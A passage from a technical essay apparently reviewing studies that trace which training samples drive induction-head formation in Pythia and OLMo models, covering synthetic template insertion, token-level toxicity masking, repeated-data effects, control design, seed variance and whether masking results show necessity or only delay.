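Synthetic samples worked better than natural ones up to 50,000 samples, but natural samples were better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text ran out of variety, which is plausible because it came from about 900 templates. Each template appears about 14 times on average in 12,500 samples and about 110 times in 100,000. Spreading out the synthetic samples worked better than adding them in a single block when the amounts were small, but the single block was better at the largest amount. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this second reversal.

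### What the top samples look like

The top-ranked samples for the 14M model contain repetition at several scales. One is an XML file of color settings, in which long blocks of encoded data recur almost unchanged under labels such as "ANSIBrightBlueColor". Another lists courses at a Romanian university, with the same coordinates and the same code of several hundred characters in consecutive rows. A mathematics question about topological spaces repeats a few symbols, and a short PHP program reuses its variable names. Some samples consist only of a few characters, such as "Aczg", repeated many times.

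Chen and colleagues also ranked samples for induction heads in two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B. The repetition in these samples is often looser than in Pythia's. One sample is an alphabetical list of words beginning with "emb", another lists episodes of a television series by number, and a third repeats the name of a medicine with a different misspelling each time. Induction heads in larger models may therefore respond to repeated structure as well as exact repetition. However, the OLMo models also trained on different data from Pythia, which could explain some of the difference. Retraining was too expensive at that size, so nobody has tested whether these samples affect the heads.

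There is some reason to be suspicious of the meaningless strings' high influence. A model can predict the next character in a long run of A's from the rule that A follows A, without looking further back, so it isn't obvious what an induction head would learn from such a run. Influence functions also sometimes rank documents full of repeated tokens highly for outcomes unrelated to copying. In *IF-GUIDE*, a study of toxic language, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found such documents among their unexplained outliers.

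The same samples score much lower for non-induction heads, which is evidence against a purely general artifact. But the retraining runs masked or inserted groups of very different samples, so they don't show that every type contributed. Retraining once with only the repeated single-character sequences masked, and once with only the structured files masked, would show which of them matter.

### From natural samples to synthetic ones

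If the structure of the top samples matters more than their content, artificial text with the same structure should also speed up the head. Chen and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Take the 2,000 samples with the highest scores for the 14M model's induction head and convert them from tokens back to text.
2. Ask a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, to ignore the subject matter and describe each sample's structure as a template, with fixed parts and fields to fill in. This gave about 900 distinct templates.
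3. Ask the same model to write a short Python program for each template. The program fills in the fields and repeats the pattern until the text reaches the required length.

They inserted 100,000 synthetic samples in the 14M model, 20,000 in each of the 31M and 70M models, and 10,000 in the 160M model, at the same steps as the natural samples. For the 160M model they also made a second set of templates from that model's own ranking. The table shows the induction score at the end of the training interval:

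| Model | Source of the templates | Without synthetic text | With synthetic text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +0.053 |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +0.051 |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +0.048 |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +0.050 |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +0.013 |

The templates from the smallest model raised the score by about 0.05 in every model, even though the dose fell from 9.8 percent of the scored samples in the 14M model to 1.2 percent in the 160M model. These scores were measured at the end of a short interval, so they mostly reflect how fast the heads were forming. The gap might close with more training, as it did with natural samples.

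Longer training could explain part of the gain in the 14M model. Its score normally rises by roughly 0.04 per 100 steps, and the synthetic text added about 98 steps. If the models were compared at the same point in the original data, the extra steps alone could have produced most of the 0.053 gain. Extra steps can't explain the 160M result, where the insertion added only 10.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by tracking the models' loss on Wikipedia text and on factual questions. In the three models they tested, the loss curves were almost identical with and without the added data. This is encouraging for small amounts of added data, but larger amounts could still harm the models.

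The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same structures drive induction heads at every size, so a small model can stand in for a large one when choosing data. That would explain why templates from the 14M model work in the 160M model, but not why the 160M model's own templates worked only about a quarter as well. If the useful structures were the same at both sizes and the rankings were equally accurate, the two sets should have performed about equally.

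One possible reason is that the ranking is less accurate in the larger model. Some of the 160M model's heads swapped roles when the data changed, so a score for one head's weights may miss much of the change in induction as a whole. The 160M search also covered the first 800 steps of training, when the weights are far from converged and influence functions are least justified, whereas the 14M search began at step 1,000.

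The difference could also be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 wrote each set of templates, and a second attempt from the same samples might have been better or worse. The two results for the 160M model also differ by only 0.037, while a single head in that model lost 0.26 in another experiment. To separate these explanations, researchers could skip the templates, add the natural samples ranked by each model to the 160M model's training data, and repeat each run with several seeds. If the 14M model's samples still worked better, the likely cause would be noisier attribution in the larger model.

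Evidence from toxic language supports using small models for ranking, but not the stronger claim about structure. Coalson and colleagues scored the same training data with models from 160 million to about 1 billion parameters and used each model's scores to train the others. Larger scoring models gave no consistent improvement, and in several cases the smallest did about as well as the largest. The success of a small model's ranking doesn't show that the large model learns from the data in the same way.

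### Removing documents and removing tokens

Removing whole documents by influence score sometimes fails. The toxicity case that Matlin and colleagues discuss is the first experiment in *IF-GUIDE*. Coalson and colleagues trained a Pythia-160M model on a billion tokens of web text, then retrained it from scratch without the highest-ranked documents. Removing the top tenth barely helped. Removing half reduced toxicity by a third, but accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13 percent and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) rose by 21 percent.

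They then made several changes to the method:

- They subtracted each document's influence on harmless completions, so that common words no longer scored highly.
- They scored each token separately and kept only those in the top 1 percent.
- They gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, because an isolated high score was more likely to be an error.
- They included the token on either side of each chosen token, up to a limit of 2 percent of all tokens.

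With these tokens chosen, they could either mask the loss or reverse its sign. Reversing the sign penalizes the model for predicting the tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ × Σ log p(chosen tokens)

At λ = 0 the chosen tokens drop out of the loss, which is ordinary masking. At λ = 1 the model learns to avoid them as strongly as it learns to predict the others. To test the results, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions for each prompt. They recorded the toxicity of the worst one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether any completion reached 0.5. These are the results for Pythia-410M:

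| Training | Average worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.571 | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Toxic documents replaced, using a classifier | 0.356 | 33.4% | 20.60 |
| Chosen tokens masked (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 26% | 20.78 |
| Chosen tokens penalized (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 9% | 21.88 |

Masking 2 percent of tokens roughly halved toxicity without reducing fluency. It even did slightly better than filtering documents with the same classifier that graded the completions. A penalty stronger than λ = 1 made training unstable, and the models tended to repeat tokens indefinitely.

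The improvement over removing documents can't be attributed to finer selection alone, because the scoring formula also changed. The results were also sensitive to how many neighboring tokens the selection included. With the penalty on, 43 percent of prompts had a toxic completion when it included none, 9 percent when it included one on each side, and 45 percent when it included two. The experiment had no run that masked 2 percent of tokens at random. A random mask seems unlikely to halve toxicity, but the comparison would show how much of the effect depends on the scores.

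Only the masking result is relevant to tracing a head's origins. Penalizing repeated tokens would train the model not to copy, so a missing induction head would show that training can suppress the head, but not that ordinary training on those tokens had produced it.

Removing whole documents may have worked better for induction heads because a repetitive XML file contains useful tokens throughout, while a toxic passage may be a few words in a long, otherwise harmless page. The studies also took their measurements at different times. Coalson and colleagues tested finished models, while Chen and colleagues tracked the heads as they formed and found that the effect faded by the end of training. Removing toxic documents might also have delayed toxic behavior without preventing it.

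A natural next step would be to apply token-level scores to induction heads. This could show whether the useful signal in a top-ranked sample comes from the second appearance of each pattern, as the copying account predicts. It would also need a much smaller dose.

### When repeated data does harm

Duplicating samples can itself damage induction heads, as Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest copies of a small subset. When copies made up 10 percent of the tokens, the damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. A few copies of a large subset did little harm, as did a great many copies of a tiny one. Repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform about as well as one half its size.

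Repeated data hurt copying more than general prediction. With 3 percent repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, the models' test loss was no worse than that of a model 1.15 times smaller. On a *Harry Potter* paragraph copied 11 times, some performed like models 3 times smaller. Their prefix-matching scores were, on average, like those of models about 1.5 times smaller. At the second appearance of "Dursleys", a two-layer model trained on unique text gave the final "leys" a probability of 44 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for one trained with repeated data.

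Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorization takes up capacity that the model would otherwise use for general rules, and they illustrate this with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half that size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but as a result performs like the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. That is slightly below 2.0, so training favors memorization even though it makes the model worse on new text. Memorization does much harm only when the repeated subset is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

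This is compatible with the finding that repetitive text builds induction heads, because the two results concern different kinds of repetition. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) uses a simplified learning task to separate in-context repetition, where something appears several times within one input, from cross-sample repetition, where it is overrepresented in the training data as a whole. When an unfamiliar name recurs within a passage, the model can predict it by copying, but if the whole passage recurs across the training data, the model can memorize it, so copying is less useful.

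The top-ranked samples are internally repetitive, and duplicating them also adds repetition across samples. With one extra copy of each, the added risk is probably small. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. Repeats again made up 10 percent of the tokens, and the damage again peaked at a middle number of repeats, about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one with 344 million. Their fitted formula puts the peak at roughly 300 repeats for a model with 160 million parameters, far more than the two exposures in the Pythia experiments.

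At its worst, repetition made the 344-million-parameter model perform only as well as one trained on unique text with 67 percent of the compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found a similar peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads. So overall performance can drop without damage to induction heads, although these heads may still be damaged when a language model memorizes.

Larger models tolerate less repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) studied models that make several passes through a limited dataset. The models continued to learn from repeated tokens, but the harm from overfitting grew faster than the number of repeats, especially for large models with little unique data. An amount of duplication that is harmless at 14 million parameters may therefore need to be rechecked at 7 billion.

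A safer way to encourage copying is to add repetition within each passage while keeping the passages different from one another. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) did this for models with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. The method copies spans of about 64 tokens to a later sentence boundary in the same text and keeps the ordinary training objective. At a repetition rate of 10 percent, tokens that the model could recall from earlier in the text made up 2.86 percent of all tokens. An earlier version replaced the ordinary objective with copying exercises, which improved retrieval but made the models worse at predicting normal text.

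## Choosing controls and telling an effect from noise

When a head forms later without its high-influence samples, the delay could come from the content of those samples, a side effect of removing so much data, or chance. Control runs, which make the same kind of change with different samples, help separate the effect of content from side effects. Repeated runs show how large a delay chance alone can produce.

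### What a random control rules out

A random control masks or inserts the same number of samples as the targeted run but picks them at random. Masking then removes about the same number of samples per update in both arms (groups of runs with the same treatment), and inserting adds the same number of steps. If the head changes only in the targeted arm, smaller batches or extra steps can't explain the change. When an intervention masks single tokens, the control should mask the same number of random tokens, as Şahin and colleagues did in one arm of their experiment.

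Random samples are a weaker control for disruption because a block of them resembles ordinary training data much more than a block of repetitive samples does. Inserting a block of another kind of uniform text, such as articles in one foreign language, would test whether a sudden change in the data has an effect by itself.

High-influence samples can also differ from random ones in ways unrelated to copying. A sample's MDA score is proportional to the length of its gradient, so samples with large gradients tend to rank near the top or bottom. If the top tenth have gradients twice as long as the rest, masking them removes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 percent, of the total gradient length, while masking a random tenth removes about 10 percent. The head might then form later because the model has lost more training signal of every kind. High-influence samples may also differ from the average in loss,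 subject matter and repetitiveness.

### Controls for particular explanations

| Samples in the control | Explanation it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any change of this size has the effect | Many traits differ |
| Matched on gradient size, loss, domain and repetition | One of these traits produces the effect | Close matching can remove the real cause |
| Top-ranked for an unrelated head | Samples with high scores for any head have the effect | Needs another head with a measurable job |
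| Most negative influence on the same head | Extreme scores of either sign have the effect | Influence can change sign during training |
| Most repetitive by a simple count | Counting repetition works just as well | The two lists may overlap heavily |
| Top-ranked with a scrambled probe | The scoring procedure favors such samples whatever the probe measures | A scrambled probe may still reward part of the skill |

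To build a matched control, researchers can pair each high-influence sample with an unchosen one from the same source that has a similar loss, gradient length and amount of repetition. They should report the averages of these properties for both groups, because the match is never exact. Matching on repetition can hide a real effect, however. If the high-influence samples build the head through repetition, equally repetitive controls should work just as well, and the difference between the groups will vanish. That would show that the influence ranking adds nothing beyond a measure of repetition, but the samples would still have helped the head to form.

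One control applies the same scoring procedure to an unrelated head. The previous-token head would be a poor choice because the induction head uses its output, so samples selected for the previous-token head could also affect copying. A head that matches brackets would be better, if the model has one.

Masking samples with negative influence is a stricter test because it should make the head form sooner, which is hard to explain by lost data or disruption. Chen and colleagues found many such samples, but their retraining experiments used only the positive end of the ranking. The control works only if the influence scores have the right sign for the training steps in which the mask applies. Lee and colleagues found that the same data can help at one stage of training and hurt at another, so the scores should come from a checkpoint inside the masked period.

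The scrambled probe adapts an idea from *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which tested whether a language model uses internal information about a misleading hint when it explains an answer that the hint changed. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the activations to the hint, then edited the activations along it. In the strongest case, this had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure rather than the hint, and comparison with a random direction alone would not have shown this.

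The equivalent control for an induction head keeps the same weights and curvature but uses a probe that rewards the head for promoting random tokens instead of the ones it should copy. If masking samples ranked this way also delays the head's formation, copying can't be the whole reason they matter.

### Repetition as the main alternative

Repetition is the most obvious trait of the top-ranked samples, so the main alternative explanation is that the ranking does no more than find repetitive text. To measure repetition, Aoyama and colleagues use two numbers:

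- *Frequency* is the share of tokens in a passage that have appeared earlier in it.
- *Reliability* is the share of those repeats after which the next token is also the same as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. B follows both A's, and F follows both E's. But C follows the first B while E follows the second, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore 2/4.

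Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text that imitated the token pairs of web text, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability. They summarized the boundary between models with and without induction heads as:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
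| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The fitted formula predicts a prefix-matching score of 0.5 for the best head at the boundary, so weaker heads can appear just below the boundary. For example, heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

Reliability affected the score more than twice as strongly as frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the two values reversed, because the product is 0.09 in both cases. Induction heads formed in the first kind of text but not in the second, where copying the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten. A control that only counts repeated pairs would not distinguish the two, which would make it too easy for MDA to beat, so the control should also measure reliability.

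The Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, is unusually repetitive. In passages of 64 tokens, split with GPT-2's tokenizer, its average frequency is 0.34 and its average reliability is 0.35, compared with 0.17 and 0.07 for CC100, a collection of web text. Reliability also varies much more across the Pile's passages, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.09 for CC100. Any method that favors repetition can therefore find samples in the Pile that are far from typical, and a random control will differ sharply from them.

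The boundary is less useful for predicting whether a real corpus will produce induction heads. CC100's averages fall below it, yet induction heads emerged in models trained on 64-token passages of CC100. One likely reason is that some passages of natural text are much more repetitive than average, whereas the artificial text had the same target rates in every passage.

Other properties of text matter too, at least when repetition is scarce. Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often different tokens occurred and whether tokens fell into categories with similar neighbors. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in text that had both such categories and, like natural language, a few very common tokens and many rare ones. With much more repetition, neither property made a difference as long as each token depended on the one before. A matched control for an ordinary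 corpus should therefore also match its distribution of token frequencies.

### How much a smaller batch matters

The random control accounts for the loss of samples, but it helps to know how large that effect should be. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation for the number of updates before induction heads emerge:

updates = e^13.26 × B^(−0.37) × C^(−0.62)

B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. If a mask removes 10 percent of every batch, the head should need 0.9^(−0.37), or about 1.04, times as many updates to emerge. That is a delay of about 4 percent, or 48 steps for a head that normally emerges at step 1,200. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent, −0.452 to −0.286, corresponds to a delay of 3.1 to 4.9 percent.

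This rough estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Masking a sample has the same effect as leaving it out of the batch, and the remaining samples are typical of the data.
- The mask applies from step 0. If it starts at step 1,000, as for the 14M model's induction head, 4 percent of the remaining 200 steps is only 8 steps.
- An equation fitted to widely spaced batch sizes also holds for a change of 10 percent.
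- The exponent is the same for large and small batches.

The last assumption is doubtful. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 moved emergence from about 3,200 updates to 970, but increasing it from 128 to 512 moved it only to about 810. The second increase implies an exponent of about −0.13, so losing a tenth of the samples would delay emergence by 1.4 percent instead of 4. At Pythia's batch size of 1,024, the effect is probably very small, which agrees with the negligible effect of random masking that Chen and colleagues report.

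For the run with 95 percent of the samples masked, the equation predicts that emergence takes about three times as long, rather than the twenty times expected from the data loss alone.

The equation is less reliable for predicting the absolute step at which emergence happens. It predicts emergence at about step 400 for every Pythia model, but the 14M model's score began to rise steeply at about step 1,200. The 14M model is smaller than any model in the fit, so size may affect timing in very small models even though it had no significant effect above 50 million parameters.

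The shape of the score curve can also help identify what caused a delay. Batch size affected when the rise began and repetition affected how steep it was, so a late start would suggest the loss of samples and a slow rise would suggest the loss of repetition. This is only supporting evidence, because the repetition result comes from a handful of models. Repetition may also affect when the rise begins, since its correlation with onset was −0.64, which is too large to treat as zero with so little data.

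### How far MDA's own controls go

Chen and colleagues tested the repetition explanation with a matched baseline, "Controlled Random". They inserted samples chosen without the influence ranking that resembled the high-influence ones in token pairs and triples, entropy (how unpredictable the tokens are) and domain (the kind of source). The high-influence samples still strengthened the induction head more than the matched samples did. They concluded that MDA finds more than repeated token sequences.

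This is their most relevant control, and it makes an explanation based only on pair counts less likely. How much less likely depends on how they matched the pairs, which they don't specify. Suppose the high-influence set consists of two samples, "A B … A B" and "C D … C D". A control set with two copies of "A B … C D" would have the same pair counts, but no pair would occur twice within a sample, so the model would have nothing to copy. Even matching pairs within each sample might not account for differences in reliability, or for the long blocks of encoded data that recur in the XML files.

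Chen and colleagues also used the matched baseline only for insertion. They did not mask equally repetitive samples with lower scores, so the delay after masking could still come from losing repetition in general.

They also did not compare MDA with a ranking by repetition alone, such as the 100,000 samples with the most frequent and reliable repeats. If the two lists shared 80,000 samples, each retraining run would mask only 20,000 samples that the other did not, and comparing the runs would show little. A better test would use only the samples on which the lists disagree. One arm would mask samples with high influence but ordinary repetition, and the other would mask very repetitive samples with ordinary influence. If only the second arm delayed the head's formation, ranking by repetition would be the better way to find the data behind it.

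Comparing heads addresses a different objection, that the top-ranked samples have large gradients throughout the model. In the 14M model, Chen and colleagues found that induction heads shared many top samples, which scored about ten times higher for these heads than for most others. They also found that retraining changed several induction heads together.

Only the retraining result shows an effect of the data. The overlap and the tenfold gap compare scores with other scores, and the gap is hard to interpret without a baseline. A score's size depends partly on how strongly the probe responds to changes in a head's weights, so any text might score low for a head that plays no part in copying. Scoring 100,000 random samples for the same heads would show how much of the gap comes from the heads and how much from the samples.

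The cross-head results are good evidence that the ranking is related to induction. They don't weaken the repetition explanation, because a list made by counting repeated pairs should also favor induction heads. They also don't replace a retraining run with samples ranked for an unrelated head, which would directly test whether high scores for any head are enough to produce the effect.

### Why the run is the unit of replication

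The sample size for a claim about a head's formation is the number of training runs, because each run produces only one formation date for the head, even if it uses a million samples. All the samples in a run act on weights that started from the same random initialization, so any luck in that initialization affects the whole run. Testing the head on more sequences or saving more checkpoints makes the date more precise for that run, but doesn't show how different the date would be in another run.

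*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) describes training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. On this view, the effect of removing data is a change in that distribution, and training once with the data and once without it gives one draw from each distribution. The paper defines several measures of this change. Mean influence is the difference in the average outcome, and variance influence is the difference in how much the outcome varies between runs. Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions, so it responds to changes in their shape as well as their average.

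These measures can disagree about which data matters most. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a neighboring point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

The same could happen with a head. Suppose it forms at steps 1,190, 1,200, 1,200 and 1,210 in four unaltered runs, and at steps 1,000, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,400 in four runs trained without certain samples. The average is 1,200 in both groups, but the samples evidently made the timing more regular. A study should therefore report every run and not only the averages, including any run in which the head never formed, since leaving those out would hide the strongest effects.

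### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose masking delays a head's formation by 90 steps, and the step at which the head forms varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 40 steps. With n independent runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference in means is 40 × √(2/n) steps.

| Runs per arm | Standard error (steps) | Delay in standard errors | Needed for significance |
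|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 1.6 | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 40 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 28 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 20 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The last column gives the usual 5 percent threshold when the spread is estimated from the same runs. With one run per arm, the spread can't be estimated, so the figure of 40 steps would have to come from elsewhere. Even then, the delay is only 1.6 standard errors. With two runs per arm, the estimate is so rough that the threshold is very high. Four runs per arm are enough in this example.

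A simpler check makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If masking had no effect, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four masked runs would form the head later than all four unmasked runs. With three runs per arm, the chance is 1 in 20, so a test of delay alone needs at least three runs per arm to reach the 5 percent level.

The control arms need as many runs as the targeted arm, and each random-control run should draw its own samples. A single draw can mislead, as *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found when removing random sets of heads from trained models.

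Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. In a paired design, each masked run has the same starting weights and data order as one unmasked run, and the analysis uses the difference within each pair. If the dates within pairs are correlated at 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is 40 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 25 steps. Four pairs then give a standard error of about 13 steps, so the 90-step delay is about 7 standard errors. The benefit is smaller if the intervention makes the paired runs diverge.

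Adding seeds to a Pythia experiment takes extra work because a new seed changes the samples, so the old ranking no longer applies. Researchers can rank the samples again for every seed, which takes about 12 GPU-hours for the 14M model. Or they can keep the data fixed and change only the starting weights, which takes less compute but leaves out the variation from data order.

### How much runs differ

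Van der Wal and colleagues studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers to multiple-choice questions. For most of training, their agreement was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

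The public checkpoints are too far apart to show how much the formation date varies, but van der Wal and colleagues also released the shuffled data for each seed. Researchers could retrain the small models on this data for 2,000 steps, about 1.4 percent of a full run, and save checkpoints often enough to measure the variation.

There is some reason to expect noise in this period. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the predictions of models trained with different seeds and describes a late phase in which larger models' predictions slowly become more alike again after growing apart. That phase seems to begin at about the time induction heads form, so the runs may be especially different just before it. However, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that susceptibilities to induction patterns followed very regular curves across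 the seeds of a small model, so the stages of development may be consistent even if their exact timing is not.

The most direct figures come from repeated runs by Aoyama and colleagues. In their setup with the most tokens per update, the closest to Pythia's, the standard deviation of the emergence point was about 8 percent. For a head that emerges at step 1,200, that is 96 steps, more than twice the spread in the example above. With four unpaired runs per arm, a 90-step delay would be only 1.3 standard errors. The 4 percent delay from losing a tenth of each batch would take about 32 runs per arm to reach two standard errors. The 8 percent estimate is very uncertain because it comes from three runs, but it shows why an assumed spread is not enough to judge whether a result is real.

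### What MDA's seed checks cover

Chen and colleagues varied the random seed and found that the top samples were stable, so randomness in the scoring has little effect on which samples they choose. But they repeated only the ranking, which doesn't show that masking those samples would delay the head equally in another training run.

The evidence from retraining is more limited:

| Experiment | What it shows about variation between runs |
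|---|---|
| Masking and insertion in four models | All arms use Pythia's original seeds |
| Swapping samples between stages of training | The gap exceeds three standard errors, with no number of runs given |
| Comparing ways to insert samples | 25 runs cover 25 conditions, with one run for each |

The three standard errors in the swapping experiment are strong evidence if they describe variation between training runs, but show only that the measurement was precise if they describe variation between test sequences within one run.

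The main result is still unlikely to be due to chance. Because the arms share a seed, each model's masked and unmasked runs form a pair. Random masking had a negligible effect, which suggests that an arbitrary change of this size matters little when the seed stays the same. Masking high-influence samples set the induction head back in all four models. If the effect were equally likely to go in either direction, that would happen one time in 16. The previous-token heads showed the same pattern. However, the four models trained on the same data in the same order, so they are not fully independent tests.

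Chance is a bigger concern for the finer comparisons, including the one with matched samples, where the expected difference is smaller. With the compute for the 25 runs in their insertion experiment, Chen and colleagues could have tested six conditions with four seeds each. This would have shown the effects of dose and timing in less detail but made it much easier to tell which differences were real.

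### What to fix in advance

A study like this offers many choices, and each is a chance to pick the version that gives the most favorable result. Before the final runs, researchers should write down:

- the target head, the outcome measure and the rule for dating formation, including what to record if the head never forms
- the number of samples, the steps affected and whether the code rescales the loss after masking
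- the controls, the traits they match and the comparison that will decide the main claim
- the seeds, the number of runs per arm and the rule for excluding a failed run, such as one with a jump in loss
- the smallest difference that would matter

Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods, controls and decision rules before looking at the test data, and analyzed each test set only once. Researchers studying attention heads could similarly use one seed to choose the damping, the dose and the insertion step, then run the final comparison on new seeds. Otherwise, they may choose the settings that happened to work best in one run and mistake luck for an effect.

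Naming the target head in advance matters because testing all 24 heads in the 14M model at the 5 percent level would produce about one false alarm on average. Adding controls doesn't cause this problem if the claim is that the targeted samples have a larger effect than every control, because each added control makes that claim harder to support.

The plan should also say how to interpret a control that appears to match the targeted samples. Suppose high-influence samples delay the head by only 20 steps more than equally repetitive ones, with four unpaired runs per arm and a spread of 40 steps. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about −49 to 89 steps, so the two kinds of sample might be equally important, or nearly all of a 90-step delay might be specific to the high-influence samples. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as meaning "not established". Concluding that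 influence scores add nothing to a count of repetition would require more runs.

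## What a successful intervention shows about origins

Suppose masking the high-influence samples delays the formation of the induction head, masking equally repetitive samples doesn't, and the difference holds across several seeds. Then the content of the high-influence samples affected the head in those runs. We would need further evidence to conclude that the head needed those samples, to explain why they mattered, or to claim that they would matter in another model.

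### Delay or prevention

A head's score roughly follows an S-shaped curve during training, which a simple formula can imitate:

score = 0.5 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/50))

Here t is the training step and m is the step at which the score is halfway to its final level of 0.5. Suppose m is 1,500 in an unaltered run and 1,600 in a masked run, so the masked run's curve is the unaltered run's curve shifted 100 steps later.

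| Step | Unaltered run | Masked run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,500 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,600 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,700 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 1,800 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Researchers who stopped training at step 1,500 would find the masked head at about a quarter of its normal score and might conclude that the samples are essential. By step 1,800, the same mask has almost no visible effect. To show that a mask permanently weakens a head, researchers have to train until both curves are flat and a gap remains. If they want to show that the mask prevents the head from forming, the score has to stay near its floor long after the head normally forms. Even then, the claim holds only up to the last step measured, because researchers can't tell from a run that ends at step 2,000 whether the head would form at step 5,000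 or never.

Chen and colleagues make stronger claims, that the masking result confirms the samples are "necessary" for the head's development and that the insertion result demonstrates their "sufficiency". "Necessary" is too strong, because the heads still formed without those samples and reached similar final scores. The induction score rose even with a random 95 percent of samples masked. Chen and colleagues themselves conclude from the similar final scores that the heads' formation is a "collective property" of the training data as a whole.

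Insertion doesn't test sufficiency either, because the head would have formed without the added samples. A test of sufficiency would start with data that produces no induction head, such as text with the loss on repeated pairs masked, and add only the top-ranked samples. If a head then formed, those samples would be sufficient, given the rest of that data. The experiments support only the narrower claim that the samples were necessary for the head to form as early as it did, and that extra copies were sufficient to make it form earlier.

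Chen and colleagues ranked samples only within the steps they searched, so the mask for the 14M model's induction head ends at step 1,999. After that, the model trains on similar repetitive text again. If a masked head catches up only after the mask ends, its final score doesn't show that it could have recovered without such text.

### The samples and the pattern they share

Masking a tenth of the sequences only delayed the head. But Wang and Murfet almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming by giving no weight to the tokens that most clearly complete a repeated pattern.

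Much of this difference could come from how much of the pattern each mask removes. Şahin and colleagues excluded 31.7 percent of training tokens because an earlier token pair already predicted them. At that rate, a Pythia sequence of 2,048 tokens would contain about 650 such tokens. Suppose the most repetitive tenth of sequences have 1,500 each and the rest have 550. Masking that tenth removes only 23 percent of these tokens, while a token mask can remove nearly all of them. The model can still learn copying from the 550 left in each remaining sequence.

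Wang and Murfet also used a smaller model with a different architecture, and kept the token weights in place throughout training. Chen and colleagues' sequence mask might have had a larger effect if it had lasted as long. Still, the results fit a simple account in which the head depends on a pattern so widespread that no particular sequence is necessary.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of redundancy. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 consisted of five versions each of 100 records, with answers that differed from the original by at most one token. They compared the average loss on each record between models that had trained on it and models that hadn't.

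Training on a unique record lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average. Training on a record with near-duplicates lowered it by only 0.50, because most of the models that hadn't trained on that record had trained on something almost identical. Yet the models had learned the answers to the duplicated records better, reproducing them with an average similarity of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique ones.

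This experiment concerned memorized answers, but the same reasoning applies to general skills. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that for most test examples, any single training example has almost no influence, and suggests that this is because models learn patterns that many examples share. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) finds that leaving out one sample becomes a less sound way to measure influence as the training set grows. If an induction head was trained on millions of sequences, a near-zero score for one sequence is therefore poor evidence that text of that kind didn't matter.

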